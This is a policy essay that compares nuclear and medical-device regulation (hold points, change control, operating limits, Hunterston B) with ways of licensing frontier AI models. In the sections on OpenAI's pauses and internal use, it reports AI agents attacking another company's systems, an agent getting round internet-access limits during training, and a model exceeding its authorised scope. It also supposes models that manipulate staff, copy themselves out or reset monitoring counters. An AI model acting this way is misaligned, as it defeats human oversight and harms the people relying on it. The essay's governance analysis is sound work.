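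A single project can accept that conclusion more easily than a private company can, because no domestic rival would overtake it during a pause. But the same government would be building the technology and giving permission, so the board is closer to NNB GenCo's hold point panel than to ONR. Congress would, however, give it more power than a company panel has.

### Five hold points for a frontier model

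The following sequence is an illustration. It combines ONR's practice at Hinkley Point C with the stages that Belfield and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest.

| Hold point | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | A run that the developer expects to produce a more capable model | Forecast of abilities, security measures, plans for testing and stopping | Regulator, by consent | Reserved computers stand idle |
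| During the run | A set increase in compute, a date, or a warning sign | Test results compared with the forecast | Developer's panel; the regulator if results exceed the forecast | The run stops, unless testers can use a saved copy |
| Before internal deployment | First real work for staff, or new access to code, data or networks | Tests of the limits and monitoring around the model | Regulator, by consent, for the first use and major new access | Slower research, including safety research |
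| Before limited release | First users outside the company | Independent tests, vetting of users, a way to withdraw the model | Developer's panel, with the regulator's agreement | Later feedback and income |
| Before general release | Public access or published weights | Experience from the limited release, attacks on the safeguards | Regulator, by consent, with published reasons | Lost sales while the model leads the market; later benefits to users |

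The evidence before training is the weakest because it consists largely of predictions, but it is still useful. If a developer predicts in writing that its model will not be able to plan a cyberattack unaided, and a test later shows that it can, the developer has misunderstood its own model. The regulator can then reconsider the whole case, not just that one ability. The review need not delay the developer much if the regulator examines the plans while the developer is still preparing the data and computers, just as ONR examined plans before the concrete pour at Hinkley Point C.

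Developers have an advantage over reactor builders during a training run because they routinely save copies of the partly trained weights, which testers can examine while training continues. The hold point can therefore be a deadline for test results, after which the run must stop if they are missing or bad. Stopping before the deadline makes sense only when continuing might itself be dangerous, for instance because the model has started to interfere with its own training.

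Internal deployment needs a trigger that a company can't avoid by renaming the project. First use would not be enough, because a model that poses little danger when it helps staff to summarise meetings might later get the power to rewrite the software that trains its successor. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoint for new access deals with this because it depends on what the model can reach, whatever the company calls the project.

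A limited release is somewhat like commissioning. The developer runs the model with real users, mainly to check whether the safeguards work as it assumed. Agreement under the developer's own procedures seems sufficient if there are few users and the developer can end their access.

General release can mean offering a model from the developer's own servers or publishing its weights, and the two deserve different treatment. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts if something goes wrong, although the harm already done remains. It can't recall published weights, so publishing is the step in this sequence most like pouring concrete at a nuclear site, and the regulator should want more of its questions answered beforehand. Updates to a released model would need separate rules, because a developer may make them every week.

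Three formal consents and one agreement for each major model would be few by nuclear standards. The regulator could add a hold point when it had a specific doubt, as ONR did with the reactor vessel. It could use a lighter method once the developer had handled a similar step well.

### Permission without a published standard

In 2026 American developers faced something like the last of these hold points without the rest of the system. In June President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI that nominally set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it actually created compulsory licensing. By his account, the administration then revoked public access to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be available only to a few American companies,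 at the government's request.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for regulating companies instead of models. Ball had earlier worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. He begins the essay with a disclaimer that nothing in it represents OpenAI's views, which suggests that he has some tie to the company. OpenAI had an obvious interest in having the restrictions lifted.

He didn't dispute that the security concerns were legitimate, but he complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials who decide. He expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. He doubted that it would produce a good one soon, because it had few technical experts. He was also unsure whether it would publish the standard, since the order relied on a classified testing programme.

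ONR's "adequate" isn't a precise standard either, so vagueness alone can't explain the difference between the two systems. At Hinkley Point C, the company knew two years in advance that the concrete base needed consent. It had guidance on what a safety case should contain, and ONR published a long report giving the reasons for its decision. If ONR had refused, the company would have known what to fix. If an AI developer is refused permission to release a model and given no reasons, it doesn't know what to fix, and the next developer can't learn from the decision.

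Ball's essay also explains why delay is expensive for developers. They recover much of their training costs in the first few months of broad release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that nearly the whole world will be able to buy the service, and sales to perhaps 100 permitted companies could not cover that expense. Ball does not estimate the loss from a week's delay, and someone close to a developer might well stress such losses, but it is hard to dispute that delay loses developers money.

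He also argues that developers can improve their safeguards only by watching large numbers of people use their models. A limited release would provide some of that experience, but a few large companies under contract would not use a model as the public does, and they would rarely try seriously to get around its safeguards. The release would have to include some users who would try.

The government eventually stopped refusing. Anthropic released an updated Fable model on 1 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and in *GPT-6 Astra* it promised paying ChatGPT users access over the following days. Ball had warned that a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. The models had changed by then, which counts against writing the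 standard as a fixed list of tests.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI chose to stop work at several stages in the same months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. Both decisions followed an incident in which its AI agents attacked another company's systems.

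In late September, OpenAI stopped a training run after the agent being trained got round a restriction on internet access. It also said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a model that already exists, so the pause went beyond training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

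According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI then dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that a leading developer can stop in the middle of training, or just before a release, without going out of business. They are weaker evidence that developers will stop whenever they should, because OpenAI paused when it was itself worried. A regulator's hold point is most useful when the regulator is worried and the company isn't, and we can't learn from a voluntary pause how a company would act in that case.

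OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume in August. Copying the nuclear wording would not automatically have changed this. Condition 30 requires consent after a shutdown under the maintenance schedule, and condition 19 requires it after a halt that ONR has directed. Neither covers a company that stops voluntarily after an accident. The regulator would have had to issue a direction in addition to the company's own pause, or specify that the next stage of training needed consent. An AI licence could close this gap by requiring consent to resume after any halt for safety reasons. But that would discourage developers from stopping, so it might be wiser to limit the rule to halts after a serious incident.

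In September OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede further frontier training. This would put a hold point at the start of the sequence, where developers have had the most freedom. Its effect would depend on who has to accept the safety case. If the developer's own board accepts it, the arrangement would resemble the process that NNB GenCo completed on 2 November 2018, before it had ONR's consent.

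### Abilities that appear between checkpoints

A model can develop a dangerous ability before it reaches a hold point. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities may appear abruptly and can surprise even the developer. Reactor commissioning is easier to divide into stages because engineers know in advance which steps matter, such as loading the fuel and starting the first chain reaction.

Developers have usually spaced their tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Such multiples leave long gaps if a developer applies them within a single run. Suppose a run lasts 120 days at a constant speed and the final test comes on the last day. The previous test would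 fall on day 60 with doublings, day 30 with fourfold steps and day 20 with sixfold steps. A multiple of *k* leaves a gap of 1 − 1/*k* of the run before the final test.

The gap may be less alarming than it looks. A model's performance tends to improve with each multiplication of compute, so its daily gains shrink as training goes on, and the last 60 days might improve it no more than the 30 days before them. But those 60 days give a capable model more time to act if it can use tools during training. Tests at fixed dates would shorten the gap, and testers could run them on saved copies of the model.

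Hastings-Woodhouse would require a report at regular intervals, after a set increase in effective compute, and whenever any ability on a prepared list appears. Staff should have to report an ability at a level well below the one at which the project has to pause, to leave a margin for abilities that grow between tests.

The report would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, much as any Toyota worker can stop a production line. The longer the pause, the more senior the people who would have to approve it. The person who carries out the halt should have no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. An employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but an hour's pause for a false alarm would do little harm compared with continuing a dangerous run because nobody was allowed to stop it.

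ONR can order a halt under condition 19 too, but an outside regulator would rarely be the first to know of a problem. If an AI licence relied on hold points, the developer's staff would need to be able to stop work between them, and the licence would have to require the developer to tell the regulator when they did.

### Internal use before release

Besides theft of the weights, Hastings-Woodhouse lists other risks that arise before a model's release. Staff could misuse the model, or it could copy itself out of the company's computers or speed up AI research until people could no longer follow it. Belfield's path would cover the start of training and the release, with tests in between, but has no separate permission for internal use.

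The difficulty is greater when a model learns by acting. In reinforcement learning with tools, a model may write and run programs thousands of times before training ends, so it is operating while still under construction. At a nuclear plant, the hazard normally begins at a known moment, when the fuel arrives. Condition 4 lets the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) require consent before a licensee first brings nuclear matter to a new installation, and ONR guidance lists the arrival of fuel among the typical hold points. For AI, the nearest counterpart may be the moment when a model in training first gets tools that can affect anything outside an isolated computer. The September incident at OpenAI happened during training, long before a release gate would have applied.

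A strict rule against internal use would also make testing impossible, since testing a model requires running it. Condition 21 avoids the equivalent problem with an exception that lets the licensee run unfinished plant, but only for commissioning and with a record of every test. Under a similar exception, a developer could run a new model on isolated computers to find out what it does, but could not yet use it for the company's ordinary work.

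Companies would be tempted to stretch the exception, because one of the best ways to test whether a model can do research is to have it do research, and the developer will want to use any better training method it produces. An inspector could compare the test records with the company's software to check whether any code in daily use came from a model that was still officially under test.

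## Controlling changes to models that are updated continuously

When a regulator consents to a release, it has assessed the model as it was at the time, but the developer may change it the following week. Nuclear plants change too, though more slowly. Operators replace pumps, rewrite procedures and update software for decades after start-up, and a condition of the site licence controls these changes.

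### Conditions 20 and 22

Condition 22 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handbook applies to any modification or experiment on existing plant or processes that may affect safety. The licensee must have adequate arrangements for classifying these changes by their significance for safety. As with construction under condition 19, the licensee must justify the work in writing, divide it into stages where appropriate, and get ONR's consent where ONR specifies. ONR can also halt the work.

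Condition 20 covers changes to the design of a plant under construction, in nearly the same words. It does not give ONR the power to halt a change, probably because ONR can already halt construction under condition 19. An AI version of condition 20 would apply during a training run. If the developer already had consent to train the model, the condition would determine which departures from the plan, such as new data or a new training method, needed further consent.

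Condition 1 defines a modification as any alteration to "buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases", including replacements and repairs. Because the definition includes safety cases, condition 22 applies even when an operator changes only its reasons for believing that the plant is safe. For example, the operator might recalculate the strength of a pipe and decide that it can tolerate a deeper crack. An AI developer does something similar when it decides that a test score it used to treat as a warning is harmless. If the definition covered only the model, the developer could relax its standards without making a modification.

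An experiment is any test or non-routine activity outside commissioning and routine maintenance. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors published in April 2026, gives examples of what the condition covers, including workarounds by operators, changes to safety-related software, and the planned defeat of interlocks, which are devices that block unsafe actions. A developer would be doing something comparable if it switched off a safety filter for 1% of users to find out how many harmless requests the filter was blocking.

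### Grading a change by what could go wrong

The guide describes four categories of change that a licensee might use. A change belongs in the first if it could substantially increase the radiological risk when badly conceived or carried out. One sign is a possible dose of more than 5 millisieverts to people off the site, which is roughly what an average person in Britain receives from all sources in two years. These changes usually need ONR's approval beforehand. The second category covers changes that could create significant hazards on the site but have little effect outside it, and the licensee informs ONR about them. The third covers minor changes, which ONR wouldn't normally consider. The fourth covers changes that couldn't affect nuclear safety even if the licensee got them wrong.

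The licensee should choose the category as if no safety system worked. Otherwise, it could put a dangerous change in a low category by relying on a safeguard that the change might damage. The guide accepts that some licensees count on a proven safety system to a limited extent if the change clearly doesn't affect it.

This method, applied strictly to a frontier model, would put many changes in the top category. If safeguards are all that stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen, a badly worded instruction to the model could lead to the same harm as a bad set of weights. Developers would therefore rely mainly on the exception for proven safety systems. A developer could argue for a lower category by showing that a separate filter, which the new instruction doesn't touch, would still block the dangerous answers. But it would first have to prove that the filter works against people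 trying to get round it, which is harder than showing that a valve closes when the pressure rises.

### What changes in a deployed service

Users may think of an AI service as a single model, but a developer can change at least seven parts of it:

- The weights. Further training can add abilities, and compressing the weights to run them more cheaply can alter the model's behaviour.
- The system instructions, which are text that the developer places before every conversation. An employee can rewrite them in minutes.
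- The safety filters, often separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers.
- The tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs.
- The memory, meaning what the service stores about a user between conversations.
- The permitted users. Opening a specialist model to the public changes who might misuse it.
- The agent software, which lets a model work through a long task by carrying out its commands and feeding back the results.

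Memory fits the nuclear definition badly because it changes through ordinary use, without any engineer deciding to change it. The developer could solve this by classifying the design of the memory, including what it can store and for how long, and treating each new entry as normal operation.

### The American screening questions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses yes-or-no questions instead of grades. Its rule, 10 CFR 50.59, appears in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. The licensee compares a proposed change with its safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains why it is safe. It can go ahead without a licence amendment only if the change leaves the technical specifications in the licence alone and the answer to all eight of these questions is no. Would the change:

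1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report evaluated?
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions?
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident?
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction?
5. make a different type of accident possible?
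6. make possible a malfunction with a different result?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive products?
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report used?

The licensee must record why a change did not require a license amendment and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

An AI developer could answer the fifth question without any numbers. For example, a model that previously could only write text could empty a bank account by itself once it had access to payments.

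The eighth question stops a licensee from making a change look harmless by measuring it differently. AI regulation needs this protection too, but copying the question literally would require developers to get permission for nearly every better test, and AI tests soon stop being useful. The NRC has a milder version of this problem. Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, describes how the present wording discourages licensees from adopting more accurate computer models. Under the proposal, a licensee could change its method without a fresh review if the NRC had approved its programme for validating such methods and the new method met the programme's criteria.

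An AI regulator could likewise approve how a developer validates its tests and let the developer replace the tests itself. It should keep an older requirement, which NRC staff set out in 1997, that a licensee using a new method to judge a change must apply that method to the plant both before and after the change. For AI, this would mean running the new test on the old model as well as the new one.

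The word "minimal" is harder to apply. The NRC adopted the present criteria in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) because licensees had applied the earlier ones inconsistently. The new proposal would let reactor operators use calculated frequencies of core damage and of large, early radioactive releases to help answer the first two questions. AI developers have no comparable figures, so two developers could easily reach different answers about the same change.

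### Permission for changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get permission for some changes long before they make them. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains, in non-binding guidance, how it applies to devices that contain AI, such as software that analyses skin lesions. The manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

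- A description of the modifications, which should be few, specific and testable. Retraining the software on new patient data is a typical example.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, how one affects another, and what all of them do together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The protocol should commit the manufacturer to abandoning any change that fails its tests if it can't resolve the cause. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan may no longer be able to sell the device legally. Changes to the plan itself generally need authorisation too, much as a British licensee needs approval to alter approved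 arrangements.

The FDA will consider plans under which the software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three-part structure. It also covers when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

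These plans are practical largely because a medical device has a stated purpose, so a manufacturer can compare the software's answers with doctors' diagnoses before and after retraining. The FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, and considers most changes to the conditions or patients it is meant for difficult to assess in advance. A general-purpose model has no comparably defined set of uses.

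A frontier developer's plan would therefore suit repetitive changes to one part of the service. The developer might get permission to retrain its weapons filter every month, provided that each version blocked at least 99.5% of a fixed set of attacks and did no worse than its predecessor on a new set. It couldn't reasonably get advance permission to release a model with whatever abilities the next round of training produced.

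### Five changes classified

The following illustrative classification labels ONR's four categories A to D, with A the most serious. It applies to a model that runs on the developer's own servers and could do serious harm in biology or cyber security if its safeguards failed. A separate filter checks the model's answers, and independent testers have failed to bypass it.

| Change | Category | Reason | Procedure |
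|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction to give shorter answers | C | The model may drop warnings or refuse less often, but the filter is unaffected | Standard tests and an entry in the register |
| Compressed weights, to cut running costs | B | Behaviour may shift anywhere, though the model gains no new access | Full safety tests; the developer informs the regulator |
| Access to email and payments | A | New kinds of harm become possible | Consent, then a limited trial |
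| Urgent fix for an attack that gets round the filter | A, urgent | A hurried repair to the main safeguard may open another gap | Immediate fix, same-day notice, full review within two weeks |
| Higher score allowed on a cyber test before extra safeguards apply | A | The safety case changes, although the service doesn't | Consent |

An urgent fix needs its own procedure because waiting for consent would leave a known gap open. ONR's guide similarly expects arrangements for urgent modifications to allow rapid review where necessary. The category of a change can't depend on whether the developer means to improve safety, since a well-meant repair can go wrong.

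The first classification is the most doubtful. If the testers had never attacked the filter properly, the developer couldn't take credit for it, and even the instruction to give shorter answers would move to a higher category.

### The regulator's workload

How many of these changes a regulator can handle depends mainly on which ones need its consent. The figures in this estimate are all assumptions. Five developers each make 20 changes a week that may affect safety, or 5,200 a year in total. Under a narrow definition of significance, only category A changes need consent. These are 2% of the total, and each takes 40 working days to review. Under a broad definition, any change that might noticeably alter the model's answers needs consent. This covers half of all changes, and those outside category A take five working days each. A reviewer works 200 days a year.

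| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 104 | 2,600 |
| Days of review | 4,160 | 16,640 |
| Full-time reviewers | 21 | 83 |

A government could afford 83 reviewers, though it might struggle to find them. The delay would be harder to accept. Under the broad definition, each developer would submit ten applications a week. If each decision took two weeks, a developer would have about 20 applications waiting at any time. Its engineers would be building new changes on top of others that the regulator might still refuse.

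The narrow estimate is sensitive to the share of major changes. If that share were 4% instead of 2%, the regulator would need 42 reviewers. At 2%, the regulator would not see the other 5,096 changes before they took effect unless the developer informed it. Checking a random 5% of them afterwards, at two days each, would take two or three more people. That seems a better use of staff than reviewing thousands of minor changes in advance.

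### Small edits with large effects

Engineers can usually trace which systems a valve in a nuclear plant affects, but a sentence in a model's system instructions can't be traced this way because it may influence the answer to any request. A developer therefore can't judge a change by how much text or code it alters.

Regression tests offer some protection. After every change, the developer repeats a standard set of tests to check that what worked before still works. The tests can run automatically, so even a category C change can be tested. But they detect only the kinds of failure somebody thought to test for, and they often miss rare ones. If a change causes a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations, a set of 1,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of revealing it.

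A staged rollout gives the change to a small share of users first. In a service with ten million conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times on the first day of a 1% rollout, though someone would still have to notice it. The method also lets some harm happen before it is detected, which may be tolerable for bad financial advice but not for instructions that could start an epidemic. A change that could cause harm that severe has to pass its tests before any member of the public uses it.

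If the rollout goes badly, the developer can restore the previous version, provided it has kept that version in working order and still controls the computers that run the model. Restoring the old weights alone may not be enough, because old weights combined with new instructions and six weeks of new memory could be a system that nobody has tested. ONR's guide tells inspectors to verify that a plant has returned to its proper configuration after a temporary modification. An AI developer would likewise need to check all seven parts of the service. Restoring the old version might also bring back a flaw that the update had fixed.

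### Changes that add up

Suppose a developer accepts any weekly update that raises the rate of harmful answers by no more than 2% of the previous week's rate. Even if every update passes, the rate after a year could be about 2.8 times (1.02⁵²) what it was when the regulator gave its consent.

The American nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, is somewhat exposed to this problem. It treats the safety analysis report as including the results of earlier changes, so the licensee measures each new increase from the level the last one reached. The technical specifications and the seventh question limit some of these increases, but not all.

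The FDA's approach is better here. Manufacturers should compare each modified device with both the last version and the original. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one that had a change plan, it must normally use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. An AI regulator could do the same by naming a reference version of the service and limiting the total difference from it. A quarterly review could then compare the current version with the reference version on every important test, including tests created after the regulator approved the reference version.

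A developer could also split a large change into small ones to keep each below the threshold for consent. ONR's inspectors check for this at nuclear sites. They expect an overarching proposal for a series of related changes where necessary, and an accurate register of all current and planned modifications.

ONR also expects controls to prevent conflicting changes to the same plant at the same time. This would be awkward for AI companies that test different changes on different groups of users at once. Ten independent changes, each switched on for some users and off for others, can produce 1,024 versions of the service. The developer can't test them all thoroughly, so the licence might have to limit how many safety-related trials it can run at once.

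### Changes that customers make

Condition 22 covers any modification to the existing plant, whoever carries it out, and ONR's inspectors look at how the licensee controls its contractors. A developer under a similar condition would have to control how customers fine-tune a model, connect it to their own tools or write their own instructions for it, but it could hardly submit a separate safety case for each of perhaps 100,000 customers.

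Under FDA guidance on a smaller version of this problem, a change plan should state whether a modification will be the same on every device or will vary, for example between hospitals. If it varies, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify a change. A developer could similarly define a permitted range of customisation and classify the whole range once. Software would then screen each customer's training data and run regression tests on the customised model before the customer could use it.

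The safety case would have to assume the worst customisation within the permitted range, including one by a customer trying to remove the model's refusals. The developer may also be unable to see what a customer's own tools do, in which case it would have to rely on its contract and on monitoring the requests that reach its servers for signs of misuse.

None of these controls would work after the developer published the weights. The developer would have to treat every later modification as part of the original decision to publish, and assume that somebody would remove the safeguards.

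### Checking the developer's classification

The developer chooses the category, and a lower one usually lets it release the change sooner. ONR's guide warns that inadequate internal challenge and advice has contributed to major accidents. ONR expects licensees to have the more significant changes independently assessed and to refer them to a safety committee. Because these checks are internal, ONR's inspectors also examine a sample of open modifications and judge whether the licensee classified them properly. They look for a backlog of completed changes that haven't been formally closed out, because this can indicate wider weaknesses in how the company is run.

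In the US, one NRC inspection procedure similarly covers changes that the licensee decided didn't need a full evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59. These changes deserve attention because, if the licensee decided wrongly, there is no evaluation for anyone to criticise. For facilities under a related rule, 10 CFR 70.72, the NRC advises inspectors to start from the licensee's annual summaries of changes and to give priority to changes that affect safety controls, but also to sample other types.

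An AI regulator shouldn't rely only on summaries, because the developer might have left a change out. It could draw its sample from records of which software was running each day. The 5% sample in the workload estimate would contain about 51 changes a year from each developer. If the developer had put 5% of its unreviewed changes in too low a category, the sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If it had misclassified only 1%, the chance would fall to 40%. Inspectors would also have to recognise the mistake. It would therefore make sense to check every change to tools or filters, in addition to the random sample.

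If the inspectors found a serious misclassification, the regulator could respond without changing the law. Under wording like that of condition 22, it could require this developer to get consent for all changes of that kind, while other developers continued to make them under their own arrangements.

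## Operating limits and orders to shut down

A model unchanged since its release can still become dangerous if the developer runs it in ways the safety case didn't cover, for example by letting 1,000 copies work together when the tests involved ten. The nuclear licence addresses the equivalent problem by limiting how a licensee operates its plant and letting the regulator shut the plant down.

### From safety case to control room

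Under condition 23 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handbook, the limits identified in a safety case become operating rules, and the licensee must keep within them at all times. The written instructions required by condition 24 must tell staff how to do so. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide for inspectors, gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium. The maximum number of cans it can hold is an operating rule, and the procedure for moving cans in and out is an operating instruction.

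An operating rule can cap a temperature, set a minimum number of staff, fix the point at which automatic protection starts, or limit how long a safety system may be out of service. Operators must be able to measure whatever the rule limits. The rule also needs a margin for instrument error and delay, or the plant could exceed the limit while the gauge showed it was within it. "The model must not deceive anyone" would fail as an operating rule for AI because no operator can measure deception directly. The developer would instead have to limit something its staff can observe and explain in the safety case how it relates to deception.

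ONR accepts that for some rules "at all times" may mean one check per shift. If a licensee breaches a rule, it must act promptly, tell ONR, investigate, and take what it learns into account in the safety case. Restrictions can get tighter and deadlines shorter the further the plant moves from normal operation.

Two other conditions support these rules. Condition 27 forbids a licensee from operating, inspecting, maintaining or testing a plant unless suitable and sufficient safety mechanisms are connected and working. Condition 31 lets ONR order a shutdown, after which the licensee needs ONR's consent to restart.

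### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

EDF's two reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland each had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and the control rods. Radiation shrinks and eventually cracks graphite. If enough bricks cracked badly, an earthquake might distort the channels and stop the control rods from going in to shut down the reactor.

EDF inspected a sample of the channels and used a statistical model to estimate how many bricks had cracked in the whole core. Its safety case set two limits. The operational allowance was 350 cracked bricks, which the reactor was not to exceed in use. The damage tolerance level of 700 was the highest at which EDF had shown that the core would still work, even in an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years. The worst cracks had lower limits. For example, no more than 20 bricks could have a single crack open by more than 18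 millimetres.

Before inspecting Reactor 3 in March 2018, EDF told ONR how it would respond to each possible result. According to ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), more than 13 newly cracked bricks in the sample would require a new safety case. EDF found 25. Its model had allowed for the process that cracked 14 of them, but not for those cracks causing the other 11. EDF put the total for the core at 505. This was well over the allowance but still below the tolerance level, because the gap between the two limits was large enough to cover the cracking that nobody had foreseen.

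EDF's *Hunterston B Update* (2018) reported that the cracks were appearing at a "slightly higher rate than modelled". The company said that Reactor 3 could have restarted, but kept it offline while working on the longer-term safety case. ONR's graphite inspector later wrote that the number of cracked bricks was considerably outside what EDF had expected. The table shows what happened next.

| Date | Reactor | Cracked bricks, at 99.9% confidence | Allowance | Tolerance level | Outcome |
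|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 3 | 505 | 350 | 700 | EDF keeps it shut down |
| October 2018 | 4 | 319 | 350 | 700 | Shut down until EDF has a new safety case |
| August 2019 | 4 | Forecast to stay below Reactor 3's level | 700 | 1,331 | ONR permits about four months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 781 forecast after six months | None | 1,331 | ONR permits about six months |
| April 2021 | 3 and 4 | 947 and 929 forecast after six months | None | 1,900 | ONR permits a last six months or so, if inspections are satisfactory |

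Reactor 4 was within its allowance in October 2018 but would soon have exceeded it. ONR let it restart the following August, as it announced in *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019). An important reason was that Reactor 4 was younger than Reactor 3, which EDF had inspected extensively. EDF forecast that after four more months Reactor 4 would still be less cracked than Reactor 3. The graphite inspector valued this comparison because some of EDF's past predictions were "not wholly accurate".

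EDF had assumed that every fuel brick in five layers of the central core was cracked, along with a fifth of those in the next layer, and then calculated whether the control rods would still go in. The new tolerance level of 1,331 was not the point at which the core would fail.

Some of the later evidence was unfavourable. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) explains that an earthquake would rock the core as well as shift it, and that some of the graphite keys joining the bricks could be up to 45% weaker than EDF had thought. EDF calculated that up to 100 more bricks might crack in two or more places during the earthquake. With the 49 it already forecast, that made about 150, against a tolerance level of 300 for such bricks. That level had fallen from 400 a year earlier, even though the total stayed at 1,331.

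EDF also dropped the operational allowance in 2020. The inspector accepted this because the forecast of 781 was still far below the tolerance level, but observed that EDF had not shown any margin beyond 1,331. That September, ONR gave Reactor 4 about six more months (ONR, 2020). The final permission for both reactors was based on a new tolerance level of 1,900 (ONR, 2021). ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) records that EDF's most pessimistic forecasts for the six months were only 1,024 and 1,039.

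The tolerance level rose from 700 to 1,900 cracked bricks in about three years, and a sceptic could say that EDF raised it whenever the cracks approached it. But the number of cracked bricks as a share of that level fell from 72% to about 50%, and Reactor 3 stood idle for more than two years while EDF prepared its case. ONR also had its own statisticians and university experts check EDF's predictions, and it never permitted more than about six months of operation at a time. The process was careful, but nobody could confirm the final limit by experience because the earthquake it allowed for never happened.

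ONR controlled the restart of Reactor 3 even though EDF had shut it down voluntarily. EDF needed a new safety case, and its arrangements for condition 22, which covers changes to safety cases, required ONR's agreement. An AI regulator could control the end of a developer's voluntary pause in the same way if the cause of the pause had also undermined the safety case.

### Five limits for an AI service

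An AI developer could derive its limits in a similar way. Suppose it wants agents to edit a company's software without supervision. It first tests them on an isolated copy of the software and finds that its monitoring catches every serious error for up to 1,000 actions in a row. That number corresponds to the tolerance level, and the developer sets the operating limit well below it, at 400 actions in a row. The regulator permits a first million actions, after which the developer must inspect a sample of the work. The regulator and the developer agree beforehand how many serious errors in the sample would require a new safety case.

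The limit counts actions rather than hours because a model can do a day's human work in minutes. ONR likewise permitted Hunterston B to run until it had produced a set amount of energy, because radiation, not time, cracks the graphite. The count should start from when a person last reviewed the task. Otherwise an agent could reset the count by writing notes for a new session and continuing there.

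The following table applies the method to five limits. All the numbers are invented.

| Limit | Measurement | Margin | Action on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and networks: 20 listed services | Connection records that the model can't alter | The developer tested it safely with 40 | Cut the connection, stop the agent and search older records |
| Unsupervised work: 400 actions since the last human review | A counter outside the model | Monitoring worked for up to 1,000 | Freeze the task and the agent's passwords until someone has reviewed it |
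| Simultaneous agents: 100 that can exchange messages | A count of running copies and the channels between them | The developer tested 250 together | Close the channels, stop the extra agents and read the messages |
| Permitted users: 50 vetted organisations | Identity checks at login and a weekly sample of accounts | The safety case assumes that criminals control two accounts | Suspend the account; close the service if a second one is stolen |
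| Working safeguards: two filters check every answer | A known dangerous request, sent to each filter every minute | Either filter is sufficient alone | Repair one failed filter within an hour; stop the service at once if both fail |

These margins are weaker than those at Hunterston B. EDF had a physical theory of how cracked bricks move, so it could calculate what would happen between the cases it tested. Nobody has a comparable theory of how 100 agents behave together, and a successful test with 250 agents doesn't guarantee that a different group of 100 will be safe.

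A simple count can also hide the worst cases, because one service that lets a model transfer money may be more dangerous than 40 that only let it read web pages. The developer would need lower limits for the most dangerous services, as EDF had for the widest cracks.

The fifth limit follows condition 27, which requires "suitable and sufficient" safeguards during testing as well as operation. Developers could not copy this literally, because testers sometimes need to switch the safeguards off to find out what a model can do. During a test, however, an isolated computer could replace the filters as a "suitable and sufficient" safeguard. ONR also accepts that a complex plant with several different safety systems may sometimes run for a limited time while one of them is out of service.

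### Limits and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer takes on new duties, such as stronger security or a new safety case. Crossing one isn't an offence. A model that learns to find unknown software flaws may cross a cyber threshold while the developer does everything the licence requires. An operating limit, by contrast, is a rule that a developer can break even with a weak model, for example by letting an agent reach a forbidden network.

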